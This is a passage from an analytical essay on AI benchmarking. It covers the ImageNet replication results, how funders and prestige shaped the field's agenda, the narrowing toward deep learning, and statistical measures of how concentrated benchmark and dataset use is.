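| Fisher vectors (an older method) | 35.1% | 24.1% | 65 | 65 |

Recht and colleagues split the extra errors on the new test into three parts:

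L(S′) − L(S) = [L(D) − L(S)] + [L(D′) − L(D)] + [L(S′) − L(D′)]

L(S) and L(S′) are a model's error rates on the old and new test sets. L(D) and L(D′) are the error rates it would have on an unlimited supply of pictures chosen in the old way and the new way. The first bracket is the effect of overfitting to the old test, the second is any difference in difficulty between the old and new pictures, and the third is chance. Chance cannot explain the drop, because with 10,000 pictures chance should rarely move a score by more than one point.

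Overfitting should have hurt the newest models most, since their designers had been able to learn from years of results on the same test. The opposite happened. On ImageNet the new scores followed the line

new accuracy = 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2

with accuracies in per cent. A model with 70% on the old test would get 57.5% on the new one, and a model with 80% would get 68.6%, so a lead of 10 points grows to 11.1. On CIFAR-10 the slope was steeper still, at 1.69.

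This left difficulty as the most likely cause. To test that, Recht and colleagues made two more ImageNet test sets from pictures that a larger share of the hired workers had selected. When the average share rose from 73% to 85%, the drop in accuracy shrank from 11.8 points to 3.2. At 93%, the models did 2.1 points better than on the original test. Although all the pictures had correct labels, small differences in how hard they were to recognise moved the average score by about 14 points.

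They suggest two possible reasons why overfitting did so little harm. Researchers may build only on results that clearly beat the previous best, which limits how much they learn about the test set. (Hardt and a colleague had earlier shown that a rule of this kind can protect a competition from overfitting.) Or the models may be too similar for the choice among them to exploit many quirks of the test set. They could not tell from the experiment which explanation was right, or rule out a form of overfitting that lowers every model's score by about the same amount. They also tested only two image benchmarks.

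Hardt relies on this work and on later comparisons between datasets. He reports that models which do better on ImageNet tend to do better on many other datasets. Researchers also built ImageNot, a dataset of noisy web material designed to resemble ImageNet only in size. When they trained the main model designs of the ImageNet era on it from scratch, the models ranked in the same order as on ImageNet. In *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2026), Hardt concludes that a benchmark's main scientific product is its ranking of models, and that the scores matter less.

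The results on the new test are good evidence that concentrating on ImageNet did not lead researchers to pursue worthless improvements. They give less support to the rankings at the top of the leaderboard, where much of the prestige is. PNASNet and NASNet were 0.4 points apart on the old test and level on the new one. The new test can confirm that both are much better than AlexNet, but it doesn't settle which was the state of the art.

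The replications also cover only methods that survived the competition. If a design did badly on ImageNet, its inventors may have dropped it even if it would have done well on satellite pictures, and no one would have retested it later. The neural network AlexNet set off the deep learning boom by winning the 2012 ImageNet contest, but Donoho argues that other designs, which were easier to explain and needed far less computing, could have delivered the same gain. If someone had entered one of them, it might have attracted the investment instead.

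### Whether the leading datasets earned their place

The simplest explanation for the success of rich institutions' datasets is that good datasets cost a lot to make. In a talk published by AI Engineer, a speaker from the data company Surge estimated the cost of a benchmark for coding agents with 1,000 tasks, each taking an engineer 60 hours to write. At 2,000 working hours a year, that is 30 years of work, or $15 million if an engineer costs $500,000 a year. The speaker also assumed that about a third of the tasks would become too easy each year, so keeping the benchmark useful would cost roughly another $5 million annually. Surge sells this kind of work, so its estimate may be high, but few university departments could afford even a tenth of that price.

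Cost explains why many groups can't compete, but an expensive dataset can still have serious faults. For *Are we done with ImageNet?* (2020), researchers collected new labels for ImageNet's test pictures and used them to check both the models and the original labels. Several models' predictions matched the new labels more often than the original labels did. ImageNet scores still correlated closely with accuracy on the new labels among the weaker half of the models, but less closely among the stronger half.

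Poor labels may matter less than this suggests, because a test with many small errors can still put models in the right order. The Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' *Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, which summarises work by Hardt's group, reports that when labellers are unreliable, the best policy for comparing models is to collect just one label for each item and spend the money on more items rather than on checking the same ones again.

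The agreement between the rankings helps to defend ImageNet, but it weakens the claim that ImageNet won on merit. If an equally large set of noisy web pictures ranks models just as well, then careful labelling cannot be what made ImageNet indispensable. It may have become so because of its size, its early arrival, the software that people wrote for it, or the reputation of its makers. The agreement suggests that the field lost little by choosing ImageNet over a similar dataset. It also means that a similar dataset from a less famous institution might have served just as well, and Merton's effect could operate in that situation.

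The computer scientist Sanmi Koyejo and a colleague found that flawed benchmarks can rank weaker models above better ones and lead developers to put money into the wrong projects (Stanford University, 2025). Koyejo still considers benchmarks "a real public good", but he wants people to examine them much more closely. To show that merit decides which datasets win, someone would have to compare popular datasets with neglected ones made for the same purpose.

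### Language models and the limits of the ImageNet evidence

Hardt does not think the reassuring results from ImageNet carry over to language models. Quanta Magazine's October interview with him, *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026), describes his view that benchmarks are "fundamentally broken — but not unfixable".

Outsiders don't know what text a language model has trained on, so a weaker model may outscore a stronger one because it has seen more questions like those on the test. This problem hardly arose with ImageNet, because competitors all used the same training set. Hardt proposes giving every model the same extra training on the task before testing it. That would make the comparison fairer, but researchers can do it only with models whose developers allow it.

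People also combine a model's results on many tasks into a single ranking. Hardt compares this to an election, where every method of combining votes has some defect. Suppose that models A and B take three tests, and the model with the lowest sum of places wins. A beats B on the first two tests and loses the third, so A leads with 1 + 1 + 2 = 4 points to B's 2 + 2 + 1 = 5. Two weaker models then join. They finish third and fourth on the first two tests but land between B and A on the last one. A is now fourth on that test and has 6 points, while B still has 5. B takes the lead although neither A nor B has changed. Hardt reports that adding weak models to popular benchmarks can reorder the top contenders in this way, and that the ranking becomes more sensitive to such irrelevant changes as the tasks become more diverse.

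Finding people who can judge the answers is also getting harder as models overtake their human evaluators. Developers can use other models as judges, but these tend to favour their own output. Statisticians can correct some of this bias with a small number of human judgements, but when the model under test is at least as good as the judge, even the best correction helps no more than doubling the number of human labels would. Adding harder questions as models improve is not a complete answer either, since Hardt's group has proved that progress on such "dynamic" benchmarks can stall after a few rounds.

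These problems weaken the defence of concentration where benchmarks now get the most attention. In the ImageNet era, the field could have used a rather different set of pictures and still ranked the main models in the same order, so it mattered less who made the test. When the order depends on which tasks a benchmark includes and how it combines the results, the people who make those choices have more influence over which model comes first.

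## The case that funders and companies set the direction

Funders have often decided which problems deserve money before a benchmark's makers choose its tasks. In *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture*, Koch and Peterson (2024) argue that outside backers did most to set the direction of AI research, first the US government and later the large technology companies. On this view, prestige matters less than who pays for a task and who defines it. Koch was also the lead author of the 2021 paper that suggested a Matthew effect. Both explanations could be partly true.

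The evidence comes from archives, 45 long interviews with people in universities, companies and government, and a count of 90,000 papers published at 14 leading venues between 1993 and 2018. Some interviewees had introduced benchmarks themselves, so they had reason to remember those benchmarks as important.

### Judging AI before benchmarks

Koch and Peterson distinguish two ways of judging research. In "organic" evaluation, scientists assess one another's work through peer review, argument and citation, without anyone in charge. They weigh many qualities at once, such as accuracy, simplicity, originality and whether the work explains anything, and can take years to agree. In "formal" evaluation, someone chooses a measure in advance, everyone takes the same test, and the result is clear at once. Scientists evaluate a theory about a bacterium organically, but a drug based on that theory has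 to pass a clinical trial, which is a formal evaluation. Most sciences use both methods. AI is unusual because formal evaluation came to dominate the field.

Early AI researchers disagreed about what they were trying to build. John McCarthy hoped to produce intelligence with formal logic, Marvin Minsky with many simple modules working together, and Frank Rosenblatt with artificial neurons. Computers were too weak to test these ideas on much more than puzzles, so experiments couldn't settle the argument.

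J. C. R. Licklider, who ran the early computing programmes of the defence agency DARPA (then called ARPA) from 1962 to 1964, had the motto "Fund people, not projects!" The agency gave the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) $2.2 million in 1963, and for three decades leading researchers there, at Stanford and at Carnegie Mellon received two to three million dollars a year with few conditions. Edward Feigenbaum, a recipient, recalled that students of the right people were "in", and that grant holders helped the agency plan its next projects. According to a history DARPA commissioned, its managers in the 1980s judged progress partly by how nervous the speakers looked.

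Before benchmarks became common, a few famous people received much of the funding and helped decide how to spend it. This resembles the cumulative advantage that Merton described. A fair test of the prestige argument therefore has to compare benchmarks with the arrangement they replaced.

The arrangement collapsed in the late 1980s. Companies had invested heavily in "expert systems", programs that applied rules written down by human specialists, and the programs failed whenever the specialists had left something out. One medical system diagnosed a man with a disease of the female reproductive system because nobody had included a rule that men can't have one. Investors lost interest and the easy grants disappeared.

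### What the government wanted for its money

Research on speech recognition had lost its funding earlier. In 1969 John Pierce, an executive at Bell Labs, compared its appeal to that of schemes for "turning water into gasoline". In 1985 Allen Sears, a manager at DARPA with a small budget, proposed a way to answer such criticism. Research teams would use their programs to transcribe recordings the programs had not processed before, and the team with the most correct words would win the grant. Every team also had to reveal its methods. The Linguistic Data Consortium's *Language resources, intelligence, and community* (2018) reports that NIST, the neutral US standards institute, did the scoring.

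Sears's colleague Charles Wayne ran the first contest in 1987. Carnegie Mellon entered a system based on hand-written rules. BBN Technologies entered a hidden Markov model, a statistical method that learns from recordings which sounds and words are likely to follow one another. BBN won narrowly, using a method that linguists who preferred theory had dismissed as "dumb engineering". Wayne invited five more teams the following year, and the statistical method beat hand-written rules decisively.

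The result fits poorly with the view that benchmarks mainly reinforce prestige. Carnegie Mellon, one of the universities DARPA had favoured for decades, lost publicly to a method with little intellectual standing. A panel of established researchers might have taken much longer to change its mind.

In *Emerging trends*, Church (2017) argues that no other kind of programme could have won American funding at the time. That is hard to check, and the article is a tribute to Wayne. But researchers in neighbouring areas certainly had trouble measuring progress. *Workshop on the Evaluation of Natural Language Processing Systems*, a report on a December 1988 meeting, describes groups that could compare a system only with its own earlier versions because the field had not agreed on test sets.

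DARPA's main contribution to benchmarks was to attach grants to the scores. Liberman's *From Human Language Technology to Human Language Science* credits the agency with inventing the open competition on a common task as a way to manage research. But Highleyman had been mailing his punch cards to other laboratories 25 years earlier, so it would be an exaggeration to call benchmarks a government invention.

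Conferences later ran their own contests without DARPA or NIST, some with company sponsors. DARPA's money can't fully explain why researchers who didn't depend on it took up the practice. They may simply have found it useful. According to a talk abstract from the American scientific association AAAS (2011), the contests began as insurance against fraud and turned out to be a very good way for researchers to exchange technical ideas.

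### From many methods to one

For about 25 years, machine-learning researchers used benchmarks and still worked on many methods, including decision trees, neural networks, support vector machines (which separate classes of data by the widest possible margin) and several kinds of probability model. Data and computing power were scarce, so these methods often scored about equally well, and researchers could choose between them based on other qualities. Papers often included a learning curve, which plots accuracy against the number of training examples. A method that learned from little data would look good on such a plot even if its best score was ordinary.

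Koch and Peterson date the change to the neural network AlexNet's victory in the 2012 ImageNet contest. AlexNet's design closely resembled that of LeNet, a 1989 network, but AlexNet ran on graphics chips and had 60 million parameters (adjustable numbers), compared with LeNet's 10,000 or so. Its success suggested that researchers could raise scores simply by training larger networks on more data, a strategy known as scaling.

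To measure what happened next, Koch and Peterson searched the titles, abstracts and topics of their 90,000 papers for keywords belonging to five approaches. They then estimated how often papers on each approach appeared and looked for statistically significant changes. The rate for deep learning, which uses neural networks with many layers, rose sharply in 2013, while the rates for the others stayed roughly flat. Koch and Peterson call the result a "monoculture", meaning one approach has grown at the expense of the rest.

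"Monoculture" is a strong word for this. Suppose a field publishes 1,000 papers a year, 100 of them on decision trees. If it grows to 5,000 papers and still publishes 100 on decision trees, their share falls from 10% to 2% even though nobody has stopped working on them. Some of deep learning's growth may have come from newcomers who would not otherwise have joined the field. The count also does not show whether researchers switched because of pressure from benchmarks or simply because deep learning worked better.

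Scaling moved influence towards companies because they had the data, chips and money. Google set up a deep learning laboratory in 2011 and Facebook followed in 2013. By 2022 the US government was spending more than $6 billion a year on AI research, while Google, Microsoft and Meta together spent at least $20 billion. Kenneth Church, who had worked at the Chinese technology company Baidu, told Koch and Peterson that "NIST no longer matters". Companies still published papers and gave away datasets and code, which encouraged academics to work on problems that interested the companies.

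Several people at Apple, Google and Microsoft said in the interviews that the largest companies had locked the field into scaling. A principal scientist at Apple, who asked not to be named, called it the "path of least resistance". More data and computation were sure to bring some improvement, but nobody could schedule an intellectual breakthrough. Companies now also have a commercial reason to care about benchmark scores. *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Culture* (2026) argues that the benchmarks they highlight serve market positioning more than scientific evaluation.

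### Why benchmarks and deep learning suit each other

Koch and Peterson think that benchmarks and deep learning strengthened each other. Benchmarks reward accuracy, and large neural networks gain more accuracy from extra data and computing power than other methods do. These networks therefore win, and their backers pay for still larger ones. But nobody can explain in detail how a network with billions of parameters reaches its answers, so theorists struggle to prove anything useful about it and reviewers cannot easily judge whether its reasoning makes sense. Both are left with the benchmark score, which again favours the largest network.

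Researchers argued about this openly in 2017, when Ali Rahimi and Ben Recht, who later helped build the new ImageNet test set, received an award at NeurIPS for work from ten years earlier. They recalled that the conference's "rigor police" had once kept them honest about their mathematics, and they compared deep learning to alchemy. Yann LeCun, who had designed LeNet, was furious and replied that researchers who stick to worse methods because they have a theory for them are like people who look for lost keys under a street light after dropping them elsewhere.

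LeCun's reply has some force, since a theory of a method that works badly may not be worth much. The exchange also shows that researchers knew they were giving something up. But accuracy need not be the only standard for opaque models. A benchmark can also record how much electricity, data or computing time a model uses, and learning curves had partly done this for years. The narrowing therefore seems to come more from the choice to reward a single quality than from formal evaluation itself.

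*The Social Structure of Scientific Evaluation*, a later version of the paper that is still listed as a preprint, centres its abstract on this mutual reinforcement. The 2024 abstract described a US government intervention that reoriented the field. The new one does not mention the government and attributes the dominance of benchmarks to their "intricate symbiosis" with deep learning. This change slightly weakens the case that funders were decisive, because if benchmarks and deep learning suited each other so well, any rich backer who cared about accuracy might have produced much the same result.

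### How scores reduce conflict

A funder can influence research by choosing the test, without telling researchers what to think. *State-of-the-Art* (Campolo, 2025), a commentary in *Digital Society*, compares benchmarks with the cost-benefit analyses of the US Army Corps of Engineers. The historian Theodore Porter found that the engineers adopted these calculations when political pressure cast doubt on their expert judgement. Speech researchers likewise accepted DARPA's tests when they were short of money and Pierce had questioned their honesty.

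The linguist Mark Liberman remembered a colleague complaining that formal evaluation was "like being in first grade again". But researchers who had objected to funders grading them soon came to like the tests, and ran them whenever they changed a model. Liberman compared this to gambling and called it "addictive". Campolo concludes that benchmarks both discipline researchers and motivate them.

Benchmarks also calm disputes. Two groups that disagree about the nature of language can still compete to transcribe the most words and agree on the result. Campolo thinks this makes research more orderly but also more conservative. When a benchmark becomes too easy, researchers build a harder one and continue in much the same way, so they plan for a future that looks like an extension of the present.

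These are hypotheses, and Campolo offers no new data to test them. The dispute over alchemy shows that scores do not settle every argument. But he usefully points out that results on a benchmark cannot explain why researchers accepted that benchmark. Once they accept it, they argue about how to raise the score and have less reason to ask whether the task was worth setting.

### Ideas that need time

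According to the University of Chicago's *Cultural Evolution and Deep Learning*, Koch regards evaluation as forward-looking because what researchers publish and promote affects where the field goes next. *Position*, an International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) paper by Lotfi, Iranmanesh and colleagues (2026), develops this idea. They borrow the biological term "exaptation" for a trait that evolved for one purpose and later serves another, such as the small jawbones of early mammals' ancestors that ended up in the middle ear. Ideas can find new uses too, but only if someone keeps them alive in the meantime. Lotfi and colleagues argue that benchmarks impose an "exaptation tax" by making it harder for ideas to survive until their value becomes clear.

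Suppose that an established method scores 80 on a benchmark and improves by one point a year. A new method scores 70 but would improve by four points a year if people kept working on it, so it would take the lead after a little more than three years. If funders and reviewers stop supporting it after two years, when it trails by 78 to 82, nobody will learn how good it could have been. But at that point they can't distinguish it from a method that will never improve past 78, and supporting every such method would waste a lot of money.

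New methods also start at a disadvantage. Researchers have spent years tuning the established method and writing software for it, so the inventor of an alternative has to do much of the same tuning and programming before the two can be compared fairly.

The paper's historical examples give the argument only limited support. One concerns generative adversarial networks, in which one neural network makes pictures while another tries to tell them from real ones. In 2014, the inventors did not claim that their pictures were better than those of existing methods, and one reviewer thought their paper might not be "quite strong enough" for the conference now called NeurIPS. The conference accepted it, and it became one of the most cited papers in machine learning. It may have come close to rejection, but reviewers in the benchmark era still accepted a promising idea without a record score.

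Machine translation is another example. Researchers had published neural approaches by 1997, but statistical systems dominated until the mid-2010s, when neural ones began to outperform them. Lotfi and colleagues argue that benchmarks and the tools built around the older systems delayed the change. They also say that neural translation became competitive once computing power, data and training methods had matured, and that benchmarks "eventually validated" it. If neural systems did translate worse on the machines of 1997, the scores were correct. Showing that benchmarks delayed the change would require evidence that researchers or funders abandoned neural translation because of its scores, and that more work would have made it succeed sooner.

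The long short-term memory network, a design for processing sequences, is a somewhat better example. Its inventors published it in 1997, but other researchers were slow to cite it for about a decade. It later powered voice assistants. But it survived too, and Lotfi and colleagues acknowledge that all their examples eventually succeeded and that nobody can observe the ideas that were lost. They compare themselves to conservationists, who want to protect many species without knowing which will prove essential. They also cite evidence that the range of topics in AI research has stopped widening, though they accept that computing costs and the growth of industry contributed to this.

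Their argument is stronger for research on whether AI systems are safe or share human values. People still disagree about what counts as a safe system, but whether a photograph shows a bird doesn't depend on who is asking. Safety tests also lack the decades of experience suggesting that higher scores on tests of ability usually reflect real progress. A poor definition of safety could therefore become standard just because somebody turned it into a benchmark early. Lotfi and colleagues still want to measure progress, but they suggest, among other things, that conferences rank papers separately for novelty and for benchmark performance, then accept the best from each list.

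### Progress after the field gave up its autonomy

Koch and Peterson themselves give the best reply to these worries. They conclude that AI made its most dramatic progress largely because researchers had let outsiders set the agenda. When a small group of scientists had generous grants and few obligations, they split into schools that could not settle their differences. Later researchers who worked on narrow commercial tasks built systems that came closer to the general intelligence the early scientists had wanted.

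The cause is less certain than the order of events. Hidden Markov models had existed since the 1960s but were unimpressive, partly because computers were slow and digital recordings scarce. Both problems eased in the same decades that benchmarks spread. The online magazine of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) attributes DARPA's breakthroughs in language technology to its quantitative goals and common tests, but also to years of steady funding, larger collections of data and faster computers. Common tests do not guarantee success. In 2017 the sociologist Matthew Salganik and colleagues ran a similar competition using data on vulnerable families, but the data were too sparse for the machine-learning models of the time to succeed.

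Lotfi and colleagues offer another explanation for the success. In their account, benchmarks could pick out neural networks in 2012 only because a few researchers had kept working on them through long periods when they were out of fashion, and the field has been relying on those earlier researchers' ideas. But much of that work took place in the 1990s and 2000s, when benchmarks were already well established, so benchmarks evidently did not prevent all work on unpopular ideas. Such work may be harder now that a competitive model costs far more to train.

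### Where the prestige and funding views differ

The prestige and funding views both predict that rich, famous institutions will make many of the leading benchmarks. Koch and colleagues treated this pattern in 2021 as a sign of a possible Matthew effect, while Koch and Peterson cite the same finding as a sign of industry's disproportionate influence. University datasets don't show which view is right, because the leading universities tend to have both money and prestige. *Challenges and Opportunities in NLP Benchmarking* notes that ImageNet and the language datasets SQuAD and SNLI all came from "well-funded universities".

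| Situation | If prestige matters most | If funding matters most |
|---|---|---|
| A famous laboratory releases a dataset for a problem that nobody funds | Many researchers adopt it | Few researchers adopt it |
| A little-known agency offers large grants for work on its own dataset | Researchers remain reluctant to use it | Researchers adopt it quickly |
| Funders move to a new problem while the same institutions remain the most admired | Researchers mostly keep using those institutions' benchmarks | Researchers move to the new problem |
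| Researchers choose between equally good datasets without knowing who made them | Famous makers lose their advantage | Little changes |

The funding view also makes it harder to interpret figures on which institutions create benchmarks. Suppose DARPA chose twenty tasks and paid a different university to build a benchmark for each. If researchers used the benchmarks equally, each university would have 5% of the use and the HHI would be only 0.05, even though a single agency had set the whole agenda.

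A monoculture of methods can also arise without a few dominant benchmarks. A thousand equally popular datasets, each from a different maker, would still favour large neural networks if they all rewarded accuracy alone. In that case, spreading credit among more institutions would distribute prestige more fairly but wouldn't give other methods a better chance.

The shift from government to company money after 2012 may offer a way to test whether funders set the direction of research. If they do, the tasks researchers study should have moved towards the companies' interests, even on benchmarks made by universities. Koch and Peterson counted papers by method rather than by task, so their figures don't show whether this happened.

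## How concentrated benchmark use is, and whether it is rising

The prestige, merit and funding views are all explanations of why a few datasets get most of the use. Counting how often papers use each dataset can show how unequal that use is and whether it is becoming more so. The broadest count is still the one Koch and colleagues published in 2021, in the paper that suggested a Matthew effect. It covers 2015 to 2020, before language models took over much of the field.

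### The Papers With Code corpus

The data came from Papers With Code, a free website that linked papers to their code, the datasets they used and tables of the best scores. Facebook's AI researchers ran it, and anyone could add a task or a result. After someone entered a dataset, software searched new papers for its name. In June 2021 the site listed 4,384 datasets, and Koch and colleagues collected 60,647 papers that the site associated with those datasets.

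Automatic tagging is sometimes wrong, since a paper can mention ImageNet several times without using it. The researchers therefore counted a usage only if the paper and the dataset shared a task label. Some of the most popular datasets, including MNIST and ImageNet, had no task labels. Two of the researchers read the papers behind the 90 most used of these datasets and labelled the datasets by hand. They dropped the remaining 550, which accounted for 10.2% of usages. To study task communities, they kept only broad tasks, such as image generation, with more than 34 papers each. This left 133 tasks, with 49,008 usages of 2,063 datasets.

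The site included only 58.9% of the 46,774 papers that ten leading conferences published between 2015 and 2020, although the included papers had received 89.3% of the citations. Coverage rose from 38.9% of the papers from 2015 to 68.8% of those from 2020, so the figures for 2020 are more reliable than any comparison with 2015.

### Concentration within a task

By 2020 the median task had a Gini coefficient of 0.60, after correction for small samples. A task with ten datasets would have this Gini if the most popular dataset got 40% of the usages and the others got 20%, 12%, 8%, 6%, 5%, 4%, 3%, 1% and 1%.

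The median Gini coefficient depends on which tasks and years are included. Pooling all the years gives a median of 0.72. Adding the smaller broad tasks, which brings the total to 269, lowers it to 0.65, and adding 1,164 narrower tasks lowers it to 0.48. Koch and colleagues advise against giving these lower figures much weight, because the Gini is unreliable for tasks with few papers.

Tasks grow and age, and either change could affect the Gini. A regression that holds size and age constant, and gives each task its own baseline, predicts a rise of 0.113 between 2015 and 2020 for a task of average size and age. In this regression, the odds G/(1 − G) are multiplied by about 1.10 each year. For example, a task with a Gini of 0.50 starts with odds of 1. After five years, its odds are 1.10⁵, or about 1.61, and its Gini is 1.61/2.61, or about 0.62.

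For language tasks, the yearly multiplier is about 1.01 (1.10 × 0.92), so concentration hardly rose. Even the direction of this small change depends on how the regression is set up. When the regression included the smaller broad tasks, the difference between language tasks and the others was no longer statistically significant.

The rise outside language is hard to interpret because the Gini can go up while the most-used dataset's share falls. If the ten datasets in the example have 100 usages in total, and ten new datasets then appear with one usage each, the most-used dataset's share falls from 40% to 36% and the HHI falls from 0.23 to 0.19, but the Gini rises from 0.60 to 0.69. That rise is almost as large as the one estimated in the regression.

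Something like this may have happened, since researchers were publishing hundreds of new datasets a year and few caught on. Koch and colleagues repeated the analysis with Pielou evenness, an entropy-based measure that is 1 when all datasets get equal use and falls towards 0 as one dataset takes over. They found the same trend, but this measure has the same weakness, since evenness in the example also falls, from 0.78 to 0.71. Without figures for the leading datasets' shares over time, it is unclear whether those datasets gained share, which would be the rich getting richer, or the number of neglected datasets merely grew.

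### Many datasets made, few adopted

A community can use datasets built for its own task or borrow them from another. ImageNet, for example, was a benchmark for recognising and locating objects in photographs before people who generate images took it up. Koch and colleagues calculated two proportions for each community:

adoption = papers using borrowed datasets / (papers using borrowed datasets + papers using the task's own datasets)

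creation = datasets created for the task / (datasets created for the task + datasets borrowed)

They could do this only for the 960 datasets whose original task they knew.

| Median community in | Adoption | Creation |
|---|---|---|
| All fields | 57.8% | 62.5% |
| Computer vision | 71.9% | 53.3% |
| Methodology (such as transfer learning) | 74.1% | 52.6% |
| Language | 27.4% | 76.0% |

The top row looks contradictory at first. Most of the different datasets in a typical community were made for its own task, yet most of the use goes to borrowed ones. Suppose that a community has eight datasets, five of its own and three borrowed, and 100 usages. If 58 of those go to the borrowed datasets, each borrowed dataset has about 19 usages and each of its own has about 8. (The medians come from separate rankings, so there may be no community exactly like this.)

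In image generation, an extreme case, only 7.49% of papers evaluate on a dataset built for the task. By contrast, language researchers mostly use datasets made in their own field. Koch and colleagues don't know why, but suggest that language communities are larger and more coherent, or that text is easier to collect and label than pictures. They found no convincing trend in the borrowing of datasets from other tasks because many tasks had too few cases in a given year.

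These results show that researchers are creating new datasets but adopting few of them. They also fit cumulative advantage, since a dataset that has succeeded in one task seems more likely to be adopted in the next. But a large collection of varied photographs may be reused because it is useful for many purposes. Papers With Code also did not separate researchers who reused a dataset unchanged from those who added labels to suit their own problem. Adding labels takes work, so researchers who did this probably did not choose the dataset purely out of habit.

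### Twelve institutions

The most quoted result is that more than half of 43,140 usages were of datasets from twelve institutions. The Gini coefficient across institutions had risen above 0.80 in the most recent years. When Koch and colleagues stopped requiring a shared task label, the number of usages grew to 78,289, and nine institutions accounted for half of them. On this looser count, the Gini rose between 2011 and 2020 from 0.38 to 0.80 across institutions and from 0.31 to 0.86 across datasets, though the site had few papers from the early years.

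If twelve institutions shared half the usages equally, each would have about 4%, too little to set the agenda alone. The published figures do not include a Herfindahl-Hirschman index, a standard measure of concentration, so it is unclear how equal the shares were.

Each dataset is credited entirely to its last author's institution, as recorded in the Microsoft Academic Graph database. The last author of a machine-learning paper is usually the senior researcher, so this is a reasonable shortcut for classifying almost 2,000 datasets. But it can badly misassign credit. If five people at a public university build a dataset and the last author works at a technology company, the company gets all the credit.

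Dividing the credit would probably spread it over more institutions, because every junior partner would get a share. But it could also favour a large laboratory that joins many projects without supplying the last author. The number of institutions behind half the usages might therefore be larger or smaller than twelve, and Koch and colleagues do not report a version with divided credit. The general finding is more reliable than the exact number, because a few datasets account for so much of the use that their makers would still receive much of the credit.

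Those few datasets also make it harder to tell whether institutions accumulate an advantage. On a conservative count, eight datasets had more than 500 uses each: ImageNet, COCO, MNIST, CelebA, KITTI, Cityscapes, SQuAD and the Penn Treebank. Another 3,760 were used in fewer than five papers. When use is this concentrated, one lucky or excellent dataset can put an institution among the leaders. A Matthew effect among institutions would require the success of a first dataset to help the second, and a total over all datasets can't show that.

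### Other counts, and the end of the website

*Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence*, by Ott, Barbosa-Silva and colleagues (2022), used later data from the same website, covering 3,765 benchmarks in computer vision and language. Only about half of the benchmarks had results from three or more points in time. The most popular 5% of vision datasets appeared in as many papers as the other 95%. In language, the most popular 10% appeared in as many papers as the other 90%. This agrees with the finding that language research is somewhat less concentrated.

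Part of the gap is due to age, because older datasets have had longer to collect users. When Ott and colleagues looked only at datasets with first results in 2018, the top 21% in vision and the top 22% in language matched the rest combined. Use is therefore still unequal among datasets of the same age, but much less so than across the whole collection.

They also checked how complete Papers With Code was. They read 365 of the papers citing 20 randomly chosen datasets, and 14 reported a new best score. At that rate, about 291 of the 7,595 papers in the pool would report one. Papers With Code had 95, or roughly a third. Because the estimate depends on only 14 papers, the true coverage could plausibly be anywhere from a fifth to a little over half. They also found that only a small fraction of the papers citing a dataset reported any results on it, so citations are a poor substitute for counts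 of actual use.

In *DataFinder*, Viswanathan, Gao and colleagues (2023) matched the website's list of datasets to a separate collection of papers. In each of the four fields they examined (language, vision, robotics and general machine learning), more than half of the papers using a public dataset used at least one of the field's five most popular. Nearly half of the robotics papers used KITTI, a set of recordings from a moving car. The average dataset was about five years old when a paper used it. Their software counted a dataset only if the paper cited its makers and named it at least twice, so it probably missed some obscure datasets that authors mentioned more casually.

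Nobody can continue these counts in the old way, because Meta closed Papers With Code in July 2025. According to CodeSOTA's *Papers with Code · Shutdown record*, the site redirected visitors to Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets, but the full tables of best scores were no longer maintained. CodeSOTA has a reason to stress the loss because it offers a replacement, but the online-course company Coursera also dates the closure to July 2025 and adds that the old data is still public. In 2026 a member of Hugging Face's open-source team, writing as nielz_r in *Reviving Papers with Code*, described rebuilding the site with AI agents that read papers and generate leaderboards. Figures from this new method of labelling papers may not be comparable with the old ones.

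### Benchmarks for language models

Cebrian, Kito and Castro Fernandez (2025) studied influence over the testing of language models in *Emergent evaluation hubs in a decentralizing large language model ecosystem*. They selected the 134 benchmarks that had a public paper, code and data from a public registry of 248 kept by the company Evidently AI. They compared these with 418 models from a Stanford University catalogue.

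They did not count how often papers used each benchmark. Instead, they gave benchmark b an authority score of

a = log(1 + c) + 0.25 × log(1 + s)

where c is the number of citations and s the number of stars, a kind of bookmark, that its code has received on the software site GitHub. They then divided the score equally among the institutions of the benchmark's authors and added up each institution's total.

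The logarithms greatly reduce the score gap between very popular benchmarks and ordinary ones. With natural logarithms, a benchmark with 100 citations and 500 stars scores 6.2, and one with ten times as many of each scores 9.0, which is less than 50% higher. An institution therefore scores higher by helping to make two moderately successful benchmarks than by making one very popular one. Benchmark authority depends heavily on how many benchmarks an institution worked on and rather little on how popular they were.

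Cebrian and colleagues report a Gini coefficient of about 0.89 across 424 institutions. The top three have shares of 31%, 9.4% and 8.3%, nearly half in total, and the top ten have more than 60%. Three countries (the United States, China and the United Kingdom) produce 83% of the benchmarks. The researchers conclude that influence over testing is more concentrated than model production, where the leading company made about 17% of the models in their sample.

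The figures do not fit together. Squaring and adding the top three shares gives

0.31² + 0.094² + 0.083² = 0.096 + 0.009 + 0.007 = 0.112

so the HHI has to be at least 0.11, whatever the other 421 institutions have. The paper gives 0.042. With an HHI of 0.042, no institution could have a share above √0.042, which is about 20%, so the 31% and the 0.042 can't both be right.

A table that adjusts authority for the age of the benchmarks adds to the problem. Before adjustment, it gives a Gini of 0.675 and an HHI of 0.020, which would limit the largest share to 14%. The table may compare benchmarks instead of institutions, but it is not labelled that way. The Gini of 0.89 is also doubtful because the text gives it for institutions, while a chart of benchmarks by country gives 0.889 for countries. Two such different distributions could have almost the same Gini by chance, but one of the figures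 may be a mistake.

The underlying data also has problems. To find out where authors worked, Cebrian and colleagues gave the language model Gemini 2.5 Flash each author's name with the title and year of the paper, and asked for an institution and country. When the model lacks this information, it may produce the name of a famous employer, which would exaggerate concentration. The paper is inconsistent about whether they merged different names for the same institution. Not merging them would understate concentration. Authors whose employer they could not establish went into a category called "Unknown", which ranks seventh among institutions by its number of connections to benchmarks and authors. Treating many unidentified employers as one institution makes the field look more concentrated than it is.

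The contrast between benchmarks and models is weak at the level of countries. In the paper's table of models, the same three countries account for 87% of the roughly 350 models whose publisher's country is known, slightly more than their share of benchmarks.

The registry still shows that a small group of institutions helped to make many more of its benchmarks than the rest did, and that most of the benchmarks came from three countries. Because the registry is weighted towards well-documented projects in English, these patterns may not hold for all language-model testing. The exact Gini coefficient, the 31% share and the comparison with model production need to be recalculated before anyone relies on them.

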